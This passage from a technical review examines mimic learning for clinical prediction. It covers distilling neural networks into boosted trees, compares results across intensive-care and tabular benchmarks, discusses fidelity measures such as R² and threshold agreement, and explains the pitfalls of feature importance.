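| LSTM | 0.773 | 0.772 |
| Mimic of the LSTM | 0.767 | 0.738 |

The LSTM leads by 0.052 on mortality, and its mimic keeps 89% of that lead. On ventilator-free days, the LSTM leads by 0.030, and the mimic keeps none of that lead. The LSTM may have relied on patterns across several days that trees of depth 3 cannot represent, but the result could also be noise.

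Adding the static inputs to the LSTM's mimic changed its AUC by 0.0001 for mortality and by −0.002 for ventilator-free days. Such small changes are expected because the LSTM never received those inputs.

Dropping the static inputs also raised the plain network's mortality AUC from 0.729 to 0.746. Losing information should not help a well-trained model, so either the network was overfitting or differences of 0.017 are within the noise. Both explanations give reason to doubt the smaller gaps in the main results.

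### The later run

Che later repeated the experiment with a gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, and with a combined network that took both static and daily inputs. This time Che also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. A model that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the outcome's frequency, here 0.20 for mortality and 0.59 for ventilator-free days.

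| Model | Mortality AUC | Mortality AUPRC | Ventilator-free days AUC | Ventilator-free days AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct trees | 0.720 ± 0.023 | 0.417 ± 0.040 | 0.753 ± 0.017 | 0.804 ± 0.018 |
| Combined network | 0.781 ± 0.028 | 0.487 ± 0.051 | 0.790 ± 0.019 | 0.840 ± 0.018 |
| Best mimic | 0.790 ± 0.030 | 0.477 ± 0.050 | 0.789 ± 0.018 | 0.832 ± 0.016 |

These results support the method better than the first run did. The network leads the direct trees by 0.06 for mortality and 0.04 for ventilator-free days, and the mimic keeps nearly all of that lead. The mimic is ahead of the network on mortality AUC and slightly behind it on every other measure.

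The stated 95% intervals are too narrow. Most are close to the 2015 standard deviations divided by five and multiplied by 1.96, a calculation that again treats the 25 overlapping results as independent. Two other networks in the same table have intervals of ±0.089 and ±0.063 for mortality, which look like standard deviations put in the wrong column. The table also shows only the best mimic and uses the same 398 children.

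### Nineteen health datasets

Tanna and colleagues ran a much broader test in 2026. Their 19 datasets cover heart disease, cancer, kidney disease, intensive care and other fields. Sixteen have a yes-or-no outcome. The smallest has 299 patients, and the researchers drew samples from the largest. Their six teachers were tabular foundation models, and the mimics learned from out-of-fold labels. These are the average AUCs on the 16 yes-or-no datasets, with one teacher per mimic:

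| Kind of model | Directly fitted | Mimics of the different teachers |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.853 | 0.860 to 0.865 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.854 | 0.868 to 0.875 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | Not tested | 0.870 to 0.876 |
| Small neural network | Not in this comparison | 0.775 to 0.795 |

The teachers scored between 0.864 and 0.875, and logistic regression 0.857.

The paper emphasises how much of its teacher's AUC each mimic retained. The LightGBM mimics kept 98.8% to 99.6%, but this is less impressive than it sounds because LightGBM fitted without distillation already reaches 97.5% of the best teacher's AUC. The best teacher leads that model by 0.022, and the best LightGBM mimic kept 0.012 of the lead, a little over half. The XGBoost mimics did better, and the best of them kept the whole lead. The neural mimics retained about 90% of their teachers' AUC, which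 the abstract presents as a success, yet they did much worse than logistic regression.

Tanna and colleagues did not tune the directly fitted models, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the teacher. They used one fixed configuration and filled missing values with zeros. Both tree baselines performed worse than logistic regression, which suggests that they were overfitting the smaller datasets. A fair comparison would have used cross-validation to choose the baselines' tree depth and leaf size. The CatBoost mimics have no directly fitted counterpart, so their score of 0.876 may come as much from CatBoost as from distillation.

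The average also includes some repetition, since three of the 16 datasets are versions of the same Wisconsin breast-cancer data, and two of those have identical numbers of patients and inputs. Another table in the paper gives the LightGBM mimic of one teacher an average of 0.906 on what should be the same 16 datasets, compared with 0.863 in the main results. The gap between mimic and teacher is about 0.01 in either version, but the third decimal place is not very reliable.

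Averaging the labels of several teachers didn't help the LightGBM mimics. The best reached 0.864, compared with 0.865 with a single teacher. The mimics' clearest gain over the teachers was speed. A LightGBM mimic took about 7 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while the fastest teacher took 187 milliseconds on a graphics card. A LightGBM model fitted directly, without a teacher, took under 4 milliseconds.

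### Calibration and subgroups

In the study by Tanna and colleagues, the average gap between predicted risks and observed frequencies was smaller for the LightGBM mimics (about 0.06) than for directly fitted trees (about 0.09). But a single temperature correction reduced the direct trees' gap to 0.069, and logistic regression had a gap of 0.062 with no correction. So most of the calibration benefit didn't require a teacher network.

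The models rank in a similar order on the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted risk and outcome. The score was 0.093 to 0.095 for the teachers, about 0.10 for the LightGBM mimics and logistic regression, and 0.116 for the direct trees. The temperature correction reduced the neural mimics' calibration gap from over 0.12 to about 0.07.

The researchers also compared groups of patients, defined by attributes such as sex and race, on eight datasets. They measured how much the groups differed in how often the model predicted the outcome and in its error rates. On average, the LightGBM mimics had slightly smaller differences than their teachers, by 0.013 and 0.014 respectively. But one teacher's mimic had a gap in error rates 0.015 larger than the teacher's.

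The neural mimics reduced the first gap by 0.034 but widened the second by 0.041. A smaller difference in prediction rates therefore does not guarantee fairer predictions. For example, a model that predicted survival for everybody would have no difference in prediction rates, but it would fail to predict any deaths.

### Where the soft labels failed

When Tanna and colleagues trained the neural student on hard labels alone, as a directly fitted model, its AUC on five datasets rose from 0.829 to 0.863. With soft labels alone, it was 0.814. The way they softened the labels may have caused much of the loss, since holding the temperature at 1 instead of letting it rise to 5 brought the AUC back up to 0.855. Whatever the cause, the student did worse with a strong teacher than without one. The test this kind of study most needs is the same comparison for tree mimics, which the researchers left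 for later work.

The failure with several outcome classes is harder to assess. The paper's text reports AUCs of 0.985 for the teacher and 0.749 for the mimic on the kidney-disease data, but its table for the three multiclass datasets shows the same two models with an identical average of 0.779. A loss of 0.236 on one dataset would put the mimic's average 0.079 below the teacher's unless gains on the other two made up for it, so either the text or the table is probably wrong. Until this is resolved, anyone predicting more than two outcomes should test the mimic separately for each outcome.

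### When the teacher's lead carries over

The companion study of 153 datasets helps explain the variation. Directly fitted XGBoost had an average AUC of 0.872, compared with 0.882 for the mimic and 0.908 for the teacher. Tanna and colleagues compared the mimic mainly with directly fitted CatBoost, which averaged 0.876. The mimic had a higher AUC than CatBoost on 51% of the datasets, by an average of 0.021, and where its AUC was lower, the average difference was 0.010. The abstract calls the CatBoost baseline "tuned", but the methods section says it was not tuned for individual datasets.

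Most of the gain was on small tables. On datasets with up to 21 inputs, the mimic's average lead over CatBoost was 0.011, and on those with more it was 0.001. Three of the datasets show the pattern:

| Inputs | Direct CatBoost | Teacher | Mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.721 | 0.766 | 0.774 |
| 21 | 0.750 | 0.763 | 0.768 |
| 1,558 | 0.978 | 0.972 | 0.950 |

On the widest table, the teacher did worse than the direct model, and distillation reduced performance further. The weakest of the four main teachers averaged 0.878, barely beating CatBoost, and its XGBoost mimic averaged 0.860. A mimic usually performs somewhat worse than its teacher, so a teacher that barely beats the direct model is not worth copying. The Los Angeles records have 109 inputs, which puts them in the range where the average gain was close to zero, although the teachers used for those records were of a different kind.

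### How a mimic can beat its teacher

A mimic may predict better than the network it was fitted to, even though it isn't trained on the outcomes. The usual explanation is that the mimic doesn't reproduce some of the network's errors.

Suppose that 20 children reach the same leaf of a tree. Their true risks average 0.2 and vary a little, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The teacher's prediction for each child is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.10, so its mean squared error is 0.01. The leaf gives all 20 the average of the teacher's predictions, in which most of the random errors cancel. The leaf's expected squared error has two parts:

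$$\underbrace{0.03^2}_{\text{real differences ignored}} + \underbrace{0.10^2/20}_{\text{teacher error left over}} = 0.0014$$

The mimic is seven times as accurate as the teacher on this measure. But if the true risks in the leaf had a standard deviation of 0.12, the first part would be 0.0144 and the mimic would be worse than the teacher. So a mimic predicts better than the teacher when the teacher's predictions are noisy and the true risks are smooth enough for trees to approximate.

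The original results, from Che and colleagues, fit this account. On the mortality task, the mimic scored higher than the plain network, which probably overfitted, with all three sets of inputs. The score rose from 0.729 to 0.757 with all inputs, from 0.746 to 0.763 with daily inputs only, and from 0.706 to 0.738 with static inputs and first-day values. The LSTM predicted death better than the plain network, and its mimic scored no higher than the LSTM itself. All of these results come from the same 80 deaths, so the three gains are not independent confirmations.

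Out-of-fold labels can also help a mimic predict better than its teacher. The labels come from five versions of the teacher, so a leaf that averages over patients also averages over the versions. Tanna and colleagues give this as one reason their mimics sometimes outperformed the network. An analyst can check this explanation by scoring the average prediction of the five teachers on the test patients. If the average does as well as the mimic, the gain came from combining teachers and not from the trees.

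Trees may also simply suit the data better than a network does, for example when risk rises sharply at a threshold.

### A repetition on MIMIC-III

Results from mimic learning on a few hundred children are weak evidence of how it would perform in hospitals with tens of thousands of records. In *Interpretable Deep Learning Framework for Predicting all-cause 30-day ICU Readmissions*, Rafi, Pakbin and Pentyala repeated the procedure on MIMIC-III, which has about 34,000 intensive-care patients. They predicted whether a patient would return to intensive care within 30 days, as 11.9% of adults did. An LSTM took 17 measurements over time as input, a plain network took 83 static values, and the soft labels were a weighted sum of their predictions.

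The XGBoost mimic had an AUC of 0.709, and XGBoost fitted directly to the outcomes had 0.704. The researchers had tuned the direct model's settings here, and mimic learning had almost no advantage. If they tested on a fifth of the patients, each AUC would have a standard error of about 0.01, so a difference of 0.005 would be very weak evidence that the mimic predicts better.

The teacher was weak, so the result is limited evidence about the method. The plain network scored 0.705, no better than direct XGBoost. The LSTM went through the training data only once and scored barely above chance (0.549 in the results table, 0.526 in the text). Rafi and colleagues don't report an AUC for the combined teacher. A fair repeat of the experiment would need a recurrent network that clearly outperforms tuned trees.

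### How often a deep network has a lead to pass on

Recent benchmarks suggest that such networks exist for some clinical tasks and not for others. Ill, Proios and colleagues (2026), in *SLICES*, compared models on the first 24 hours of 74,829 stays in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, and 132,686 stays in eICU, a database from many American hospitals. One of the networks was GRU-D, the recurrent network with markers for missing values that Che helped to develop. XGBoost received summaries of each variable, such as its lowest, highest, first and last values and the number of measurements. The scores are AUPRCs:

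| Outcome | MIMIC-IV: GRU-D | MIMIC-IV: XGBoost | eICU: GRU-D | eICU: XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in the next 24 hours | 0.480 | 0.402 | 0.397 | 0.315 |
| Death later in the hospital stay | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.482 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.661 | 0.729 | 0.510 | 0.569 |

For death in the next day, GRU-D leads by about 0.08, which a mimic might preserve. For later death in hospital it has almost no lead, and for kidney injury a mimic of GRU-D would start at a disadvantage. The kidney injury result may reflect how Ill and colleagues defined the condition, as a rise in creatinine above the lowest value of the first day. XGBoost received that lowest value as an input, whereas the network had to derive it from the hourly record.

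Summaries like these would help a mimic too. Flattening 24 hours of 84 variables gives 2,016 columns, or 4,032 with markers for missing values, and a tree would need many splits to recover the maximum of a single variable.

Other comparisons are similarly mixed. In *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026), a bidirectional LSTM given 48 hours of measurements had an AUC of 0.760, against 0.749 for XGBoost on summaries of the same measurements. *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (2025) found that no neural or foundation model consistently beat XGBoost on eICU data. In *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (2026), where the task was to forecast future measurements rather than predict outcomes, boosted trees had lower validation errors than every neural model on all five databases. The trees received the number of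 hours since the last measurement, which the networks did not get as an explicit input.

*TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison for tables without a time dimension, with 94 biomedical datasets and up to 100 combinations of settings for most models. At least one foundation model was among the five best on 88 datasets, and at least one tree-based model on 57. But the ten models with the best average ranks, which included CatBoost and LightGBM, did not differ significantly. The typical lead of a foundation model over tuned baselines is therefore small. It may still be large enough to matter on a particular dataset, and a test across such varied data could easily miss that.

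The networks may also compute something simpler than their size suggests. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, replaced half the layers of eight foundation models with a single linear step and lost at most 0.002 in median AUC across 171 datasets. One of the models still beat tuned boosted trees with this change. This is encouraging for mimic learning because a network can outperform trees without needing all of its depth. However, a function that is simple for a shallow network to represent is not always simple for trees.

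A model can also rank patients better than another while giving less reliable probabilities. In *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs*, Raehse, Schlapbach and Chopard (2026) predicted changes in antibiotic treatment for children in intensive care in China and Switzerland. Networks given several days of data in sequence had better precision and recall than models given one day at a time, but the simpler models' predicted risks were more reliable. A hospital training a mimic of one of these sequence networks would therefore need to recalibrate the network's soft labels first.

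## Measuring how closely the mimic follows the network

A mimic can match the network's accuracy exactly and still have low fidelity, because the two models may make their mistakes on different patients.

### Equal accuracy, different patients

Suppose that two of ten patients died, and that the two models gave these risks:

| Patient | Outcome | Network | Mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Died | 0.90 | 0.30 |
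| B | Died | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| C | Survived | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| D | Survived | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| E | Survived | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| F | Survived | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| G, H, I and J | Survived | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Two deaths and eight survivors make 16 pairs. The network ranks 14 of them correctly, and its two errors are placing B below C and D. The mimic also ranks 14 correctly, but its two errors are placing A below E and F. Both models have an AUC of 14/16 = 0.875.

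The difference would not show up in other accuracy measures either. The mimic swaps the network's risks for the two patients who died and reshuffles its risks among the survivors, so the Brier scores and calibration are also identical. If doctors act on risks above 0.35, each model flags three patients, one of whom died, but no patient is flagged by both models.

*Identify the underlying true model from other models for clinical practice* cites earlier studies in which clinical models that performed similarly gave contradictory risk estimates for the same patient, and so pointed to contradictory decisions.

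Che and colleagues reported only AUC, so the fidelity of their mimics is unknown. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student model's retention of its teacher's score should not be the default evidence of successful distillation. Measuring fidelity as well takes little work, because the analyst already has both models and only needs to compare their predictions.

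### Four measures of fidelity

Let $t_i$ be the network's log-odds for patient $i$, $m_i$ the mimic's, and $\bar t$ the network's average over $N$ patients. Two common measures are

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (t_i - m_i)^2}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}, \qquad \text{mean absolute difference} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |t_i - m_i|$$

Agreement at a decision threshold is the share of patients whom both models place on the same side of the risk at which doctors would act. For example, a British guideline recommends statins above a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease. Rank correlation is the correlation between the two models' rankings of patients by predicted risk.

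| Measure | Value for the ten patients | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| R² on log-odds | −0.29 | Large errors in a small group |
| Mean absolute difference in log-odds | 1.41 | Whether many patients are slightly off or a few are far off |
| Agreement at a risk of 0.35 | 40% | How far apart the two risks are |
| Rank correlation | 0.64 | Whether the risks are the right size |

The negative R² means that predicting the network's average log-odds for every patient would match the network more closely than the mimic does. The rank correlation looks much better, mainly because both models put the same four patients at the bottom. In a hospital where most patients are at low risk, a large group that both models rank low can produce a high rank correlation even if the models disagree about who is sickest.

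R² also depends on how varied the patients are. Suppose the mimic's root mean squared error is 0.3 in log-odds. If the network's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5 across a whole unit, R² is $1 - 0.09/2.25 = 0.96$. Among children who are similarly ill, whose log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.5, the same error gives $1 - 0.09/0.25 = 0.64$. The mimic is just as close to the network in both groups, so comparing R² between hospitals with different patients can mislead.

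Some software reports the squared correlation as R². If a mimic's log-odds were all exactly 1 below the network's, the squared correlation would be a perfect 1, even though the mimic would turn a risk of 0.50 into 0.27. The formula above would give 0.56 if the network's log-odds had a standard deviation of 1.5.

The mean absolute difference doesn't depend on the spread and is easier to translate into risk. A difference of 0.13 in log-odds moves a risk of 0.50 to 0.53, and a risk of 0.10 to 0.11. But an average of 0.13 could mean every patient is off by 0.13, or that 13% of patients are off by 1 and the rest match exactly. The 95th percentile of the absolute differences distinguishes these cases, since it is 0.13 in the first and 1 in the second.

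Log-odds magnify differences between very low risks. If doctors would treat patients with those risks alike, the analyst should also report the mean absolute difference between the network's and the mimic's probabilities.

### How 95% agreement can mean very little

When few patients are at high risk, two models agree on most patients simply because neither flags them. Suppose the network flags 50 of 1,000 patients. Three very different mimics all agree with it on 95% of patients:

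| Patients whom the mimic flags | Both flag | Only the network flags | Only the mimic flags | Agreement | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0% |
| 25 of the network's 50, and 25 others | 25 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 33% |
| All of the network's 50, and 50 others | 50 | 0 | 50 | 95% | 50% |

Overlap is the number of patients both models flag, divided by the number at least one flags. It leaves out the large group neither flags, so the first mimic's poor match to the network is immediately clear. The counts are also worth reporting because they show whether the mimic misses patients the network flags as high-risk or flags patients the network does not.

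The threshold can also make a mimic look worse than it is. At a threshold of 10%, predicted risks of 9.9% and 10.1% count as a disagreement, while 11% and 60% count as agreement. A mimic that follows the network closely can still have poor agreement if many patients lie near the threshold, so agreement should be reported with a measure of how far apart the two models' predicted risks are.

### Comparing fidelity with a baseline

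Two models that both predict well will agree on many patients even if neither learned from the other. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two independently trained models that are right on 75% and 95% of cases and so must agree on at least 70%. To allow for this, Stanton and colleagues train a second student on a different teacher and measure how often it agrees with the first teacher.

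The simplest baseline for a mimic is the same type of model fitted directly to the outcomes. If directly fitted trees account for 85% of the variance in the network's log-odds and the mimic accounts for 87%, most of the mimic's fidelity comes from predicting the same outcome from the same inputs as the network.

Stanton and colleagues applied their control mainly to networks that sort small images into 100 categories. A student with the same architecture as its teacher could in principle copy it perfectly, but in one experiment the student agreed with its teacher on only 77% of test images. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, the best student reached 86%. Students trained on a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

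The student differed from its teacher mainly because training did not find the right weights. In one test, the student agreed with its teacher on 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Agreement approached 100% only when the student started close to the teacher's final weights.

Raising fidelity sometimes lowered accuracy. When the student had the same architecture as its teacher, adding artificial images increased agreement but reduced accuracy, because the student's departures from the teacher had made it the more accurate of the two. In another experiment, teachers learned from half of the images. Students that learned from the other half agreed with their teachers more but were less accurate than students that reused the teachers' half. This result supports training the mimic on new patients labelled by the network when the mimic's purpose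 is to explain the network.

These percentages are a poor guide to tree mimics of clinical networks. Boosted trees can match their training labels almost exactly, so they disagree with the network mostly on patients outside the training set. Choosing between two outcomes also leaves less room for disagreement than choosing among 100 categories. The general warning still applies. Stanton and colleagues cite the 2015 mimic-learning paper as an example of distillation for interpretability, and they call good fidelity "crucial" for that use.

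*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) varied how much of the teacher's data the student received. With a tenth of the data, soft labels raised accuracy on a set of images by 25 percentage points over hard labels, compared with 2 points with all the data. Across dataset sizes, the gain in accuracy rose with the gain in agreement with the teacher, although agreement never reached 100%. This suggests that fidelity matters most for small datasets, but these teachers had seen up to 50 times as much data as their students, an advantage missing when a hospital trains both models on the same few hundred patients. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between agreement and performance in language models.

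Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained over 4,000 models on images, sound and text. On recordings of spoken commands, an independently trained network disagreed with the teacher on 14.4% of test cases and a distilled one on 11.4%, so distillation raised agreement by only three percentage points. The most accurate students on this task learned from the true labels mixed with a small share of uniform targets, which contained no information from any teacher. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a student has copied its teacher.

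Where students became substantially more like their teachers, agreement rose more on cases the teacher got wrong than on cases it got right. This may be partly because independent models already agree on most cases the teacher gets right, which leaves less room for agreement to rise there. Mason-Williams and colleagues treat copied errors as a safety concern, which applies to a mimic that will replace the network but not to one meant to explain it.

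A physics study, *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (October 2026), compared distilled students with students trained without a teacher. Distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30 pairs of models, reducing the distance by more than half on average. Where the student had predicted better without a teacher, distillation pulled it towards the teacher's mistakes, but overall it removed many more mistakes than it added. A student with only 1,000 parameters was no closer to its teacher with distillation than without. The same could happen to a mimic made very small so that doctors can read it.

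### A test on stroke patients

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements of fidelity on clinical models. It used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. The models used 25 inputs recorded at enrolment to predict either death within six months or the combined outcome of death or dependency at six months. Liu and Yang trained on the 11,749 patients who enrolled up to March 1995 and measured fidelity on the 7,686 who enrolled later.

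For each outcome they trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine (an additive model with a few interactions), gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. They then made three copies of each of these eight models and added a different kind of flaw to each copy, which gave 32 models in total:

- One copy predicted too low a risk for a subgroup, by 1 in log-odds.
- Another reversed the effect of an established risk factor.
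- The third had a sudden step of 1 in log-odds at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

The language model GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It could send made-up patients to the audited model and receive log-odds, but it had no access to the model's code or any real patient. In each audit, GPT-6 Astra wrote a surrogate and listed problems in the model and unexpected relationships. The surrogate was a sum of linear terms, terms that take effect only above a certain value, and products of two inputs. For comparison, an analyst fitted a surrogate to the audited model's outputs for the training patients, as in ordinary mimic learning. This surrogate used smooth curves for the continuous inputs, linear terms for the others and two interactions.

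| Audited model | Language model: R² | Analyst: R² | Language model: mean absolute difference | Analyst: mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.155 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.141 | 0.209 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.269 | 0.302 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.126 | 0.186 |

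Both surrogates were least faithful to the neural networks. A difference of 0.269 changes a risk from 0.50 to 0.57, which could matter for a patient near a treatment threshold. The eight unflawed models had AUCs between 0.789 and 0.794, so the networks ranked patients no better than the models that were easier to copy.

Measured by R², the language model's surrogates were more faithful than the analyst's for 28 of the 32 models, but they were also much longer. They had a median of 128 terms, about 25 of them products of two inputs, compared with the analyst's 42. Liu and Yang acknowledge that a clinician could not read such a description at a glance. Nobody fitted an analyst's surrogate with 128 terms, so the greater faithfulness could come from the extra length, the language model's skill, or both. Giving the language model the weights of the two unflawed networks barely raised R², from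 0.947 with queries alone to 0.951.

The results also show that R² can be high even when the surrogate misses a large error. The analyst's surrogate had no term for the subgroups in which two of the logistic regressions predicted too low a risk. The flaw lowered the log-odds by 1 in these subgroups, which made up 7% and 11% of the training patients. The surrogate's R² was still at least 0.968 for every logistic regression, including those two.

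Direct queries were much better at exposing such flaws. The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits (96%). The three audits of each model either all found the flaw or all missed it, so the evidence amounts to 23 flaws found out of 24, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. The language model missed the smallest reversal, which concerned a disorder of spatial vision. In 68 of the 69 successful audits, it listed the planted flaw first.

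A script written for the task found all 24 flaws without using a language model. The people who wrote it knew which three kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors. The language model's instructions also listed the three kinds of flaw, but didn't mention that any had been planted. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well either method would find an unexpected kind of flaw.

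Most of the language model's other reports were of little use. Liu and Yang checked 1,089 reported problems against the models, and 655 (60%) failed. The check required an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds:

| Result of the check | Reports |
|---|---|
| Passed | 434 |
| Failed: present on average, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 |
| Failed: present only for some patients | 79 |
| Failed: not found in the model | 164 |

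Fifteen percent of the checkable reports had no support in the model, while most of the failures described real but minor effects. Liu and Yang devised the categories of failure after seeing the results, so the breakdown is less certain than the 60%. Audits of unflawed models listed an average of 17.3 problems, compared with 10.0 for flawed models. A hospital using this method would need a program to check each report before a doctor reads it.

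Descriptions that were faithful to the network were also unreliable as descriptions of disease. Of 601 unexpected relationships that the language model identified in the unflawed models, 11% held in the later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. Among the relationships that remained after a check on the training data, 33% held, about the same as the 30% for candidates from an ordinary regression.

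### Faithful mimics that lose the network's advantage

A mimic can reproduce most of a network's output and still lose the part that made the network worth copying. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear model to its predictions. This surrogate reproduced 92% of the variance in the network's predictions. Against the recorded costs, the three models scored as follows:

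| Model | R² against recorded costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Directly fitted linear model | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate of the network | 0.67 |

The network's lead over the directly fitted model is only 0.09, so a surrogate that misses 8% of the variance in the network's predictions can lose nearly all of that lead. A linear surrogate almost certainly will, because the network's advantage over a linear model comes from curved relationships and interactions that a linear surrogate cannot represent.

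This explains why the surrogate did not beat the directly fitted model, but not why it did so much worse. If both were least-squares fits scored on the same large sample, a gap of 0.11 would mean that a linear correction could raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. Either the network missed an easy pattern or something else affected the comparison, so a drop this large is probably not typical.

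The same loss can happen with trees. If a recurrent network outperforms directly fitted trees only because it uses day-to-day changes, a mimic can match its predictions for the many stable patients and miss the changes that gave the network its advantage. The analyst can check for this by measuring fidelity separately on patients for whom the network and the directly fitted trees differ most, since these are the patients for whom a teacher could make a difference.

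High fidelity also doesn't guarantee that the mimic uses the same inputs as its teacher, as Mairhöfer and colleagues found with random forests.

### Which patients to measure it on

The test patients should be new to both the mimic and the network. If the mimic will explain a network already in use, the analyst must compare the mimic with that network, not with the teachers that supplied out-of-fold labels.

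An analyst needs only patients' inputs to measure fidelity, because it compares the two models' predictions with each other rather than with outcomes. A hospital could compare the models on last week's admissions without waiting 60 days to learn who died. When deaths are few, fidelity can also be estimated with less uncertainty than AUC, because every patient contributes the size of the difference between the two predictions.

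A mimic can follow the network closely on average but poorly for some groups. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) measured the largest gap between a subgroup's fidelity and the average, and the mean gap between subgroups. Fidelity varied significantly between subgroups, and restricting explanations to fewer inputs may have widened the gaps substantially. An analyst who shortens a mimic to make it readable should therefore check the gaps again. The mean absolute difference is better than R² for comparing subgroups, because R² falls in any subgroup whose members have similar risks.

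Fidelity can also change over time or between hospitals. A new ventilator protocol may produce combinations of settings that were rare in the training data, and another hospital may admit sicker children. The trees' predictions level off beyond the training range while the network's may keep rising, so the gap between them can grow even though neither model has changed.

Eshbaugh illustrates this with California housing data, training the network and its linear surrogate on areas in the middle 80% of incomes. Fidelity, measured by R², was about 0.65 in those areas but 0.29 in the poorest tenth. Eshbaugh attributes the drop to the network's more curved response in the poorest areas. A narrower range of predictions could also lower R², and the paper doesn't report the mean absolute difference, which would distinguish the two explanations.

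In the richest tenth, fidelity was again about 0.65, but the surrogate was now more accurate than the network. Its typical error was 0.086 smaller than the network's, whereas in the middle range it had been 0.199 larger. A hospital that adopts a mimic from elsewhere can check its fidelity on the first day, but needs recorded outcomes to tell whether either model still predicts well.

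## Reading explanations from the mimic

A boosted mimic sums too many trees for a person to follow, so users usually interpret it in three ways. Feature importance ranks the inputs by how much the mimic relies on them. Partial dependence plots show whether an input raises or lowers the predicted risk, and individual trees show exact thresholds and combinations of inputs. All three can mislead even when the mimic's outputs match the network's exactly.

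### Feature importance

The importance of input $j$ is the total gain, or reduction in squared error, from the splits that use it, averaged over the $M$ trees:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\;\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{splits of tree } m} g_t\,\mathbb{1}(v_t = j)$$

Here $g_t$ is the gain of split $t$ and $v_t$ is the input it uses. Software usually rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. The scores have no sign, so a high score doesn't show whether the input raises or lowers the risk.

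Friedman takes the square root of this score because gain grows with the square of an effect. In a simulation with ten uncorrelated inputs whose true effects ranged from 1 to 10, the square roots were nearly proportional to the effects. Che does not take the square root, so an input with twice the effect gets about four times the importance.

In 2015, Che and colleagues listed the top inputs for the mimics of all six teachers. Mean airway pressure and the change in the oxygen ratio on day 1 recurred near the top, but the order varied between mimics. The top inputs scored only about 0.03 to 0.07. If all 109 inputs counted equally, each would score about 0.009, so the top inputs matter more than most, but none dominates.

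Che's later run gives the top five inputs for directly fitted trees and for the best mimic:

| Mortality: direct trees | Mortality: mimic | Ventilator-free days: direct trees | Ventilator-free days: mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood oxygen pressure, day 2 (0.054) | Base excess, day 0 (0.043) | Mean airway pressure, day 1 (0.042) | Mean airway pressure, day 1 (0.038) |
| Mean airway pressure, day 1 (0.051) | Change in oxygen ratio, day 1 (0.043) | pH, day 3 (0.035) | PIM2 mortality score (0.032) |
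| Base excess, day 1 (0.035) | pH, day 1 (0.039) | Mean airway pressure, day 2 (0.030) | Exhaled volume, day 0 (0.031) |
| Inhaled oxygen fraction, day 3 (0.034) | Oxygen ratio, day 0 (0.032) | Mean airway pressure, day 3 (0.029) | Inhaled volume, day 0 (0.029) |
| Oxygen ratio, day 0 (0.032) | Mean airway pressure, day 1 (0.031) | PRISM mortality score (0.029) | Blood oxygen pressure, day 0 (0.028) |

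Base excess measures acid balance and turns negative when metabolic acids build up in the blood. The five inputs in the mortality mimic's list account for only 19% of its total importance. Reaching 80% takes 41 inputs for mortality and 52 for ventilator-free days, so a summary of the top five leaves out most of what the mimic uses.

### Importance among correlated inputs

The volumes a child inhales and exhales differ mainly by the leak around the breathing tube, so a tree can use either one. They rank third and fourth in the last column of the table. Their combined importance is 0.060, which would put them above mean airway pressure on day 1. A fair comparison would also add up the importance of mean airway pressure over all four days, since its values are similar from one day to the next.

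The trees divide importance within such a group in a partly arbitrary way. *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance* (2020) proves that even when the outcome is a simple sum of two correlated inputs, two valid trees can give them very different scores.

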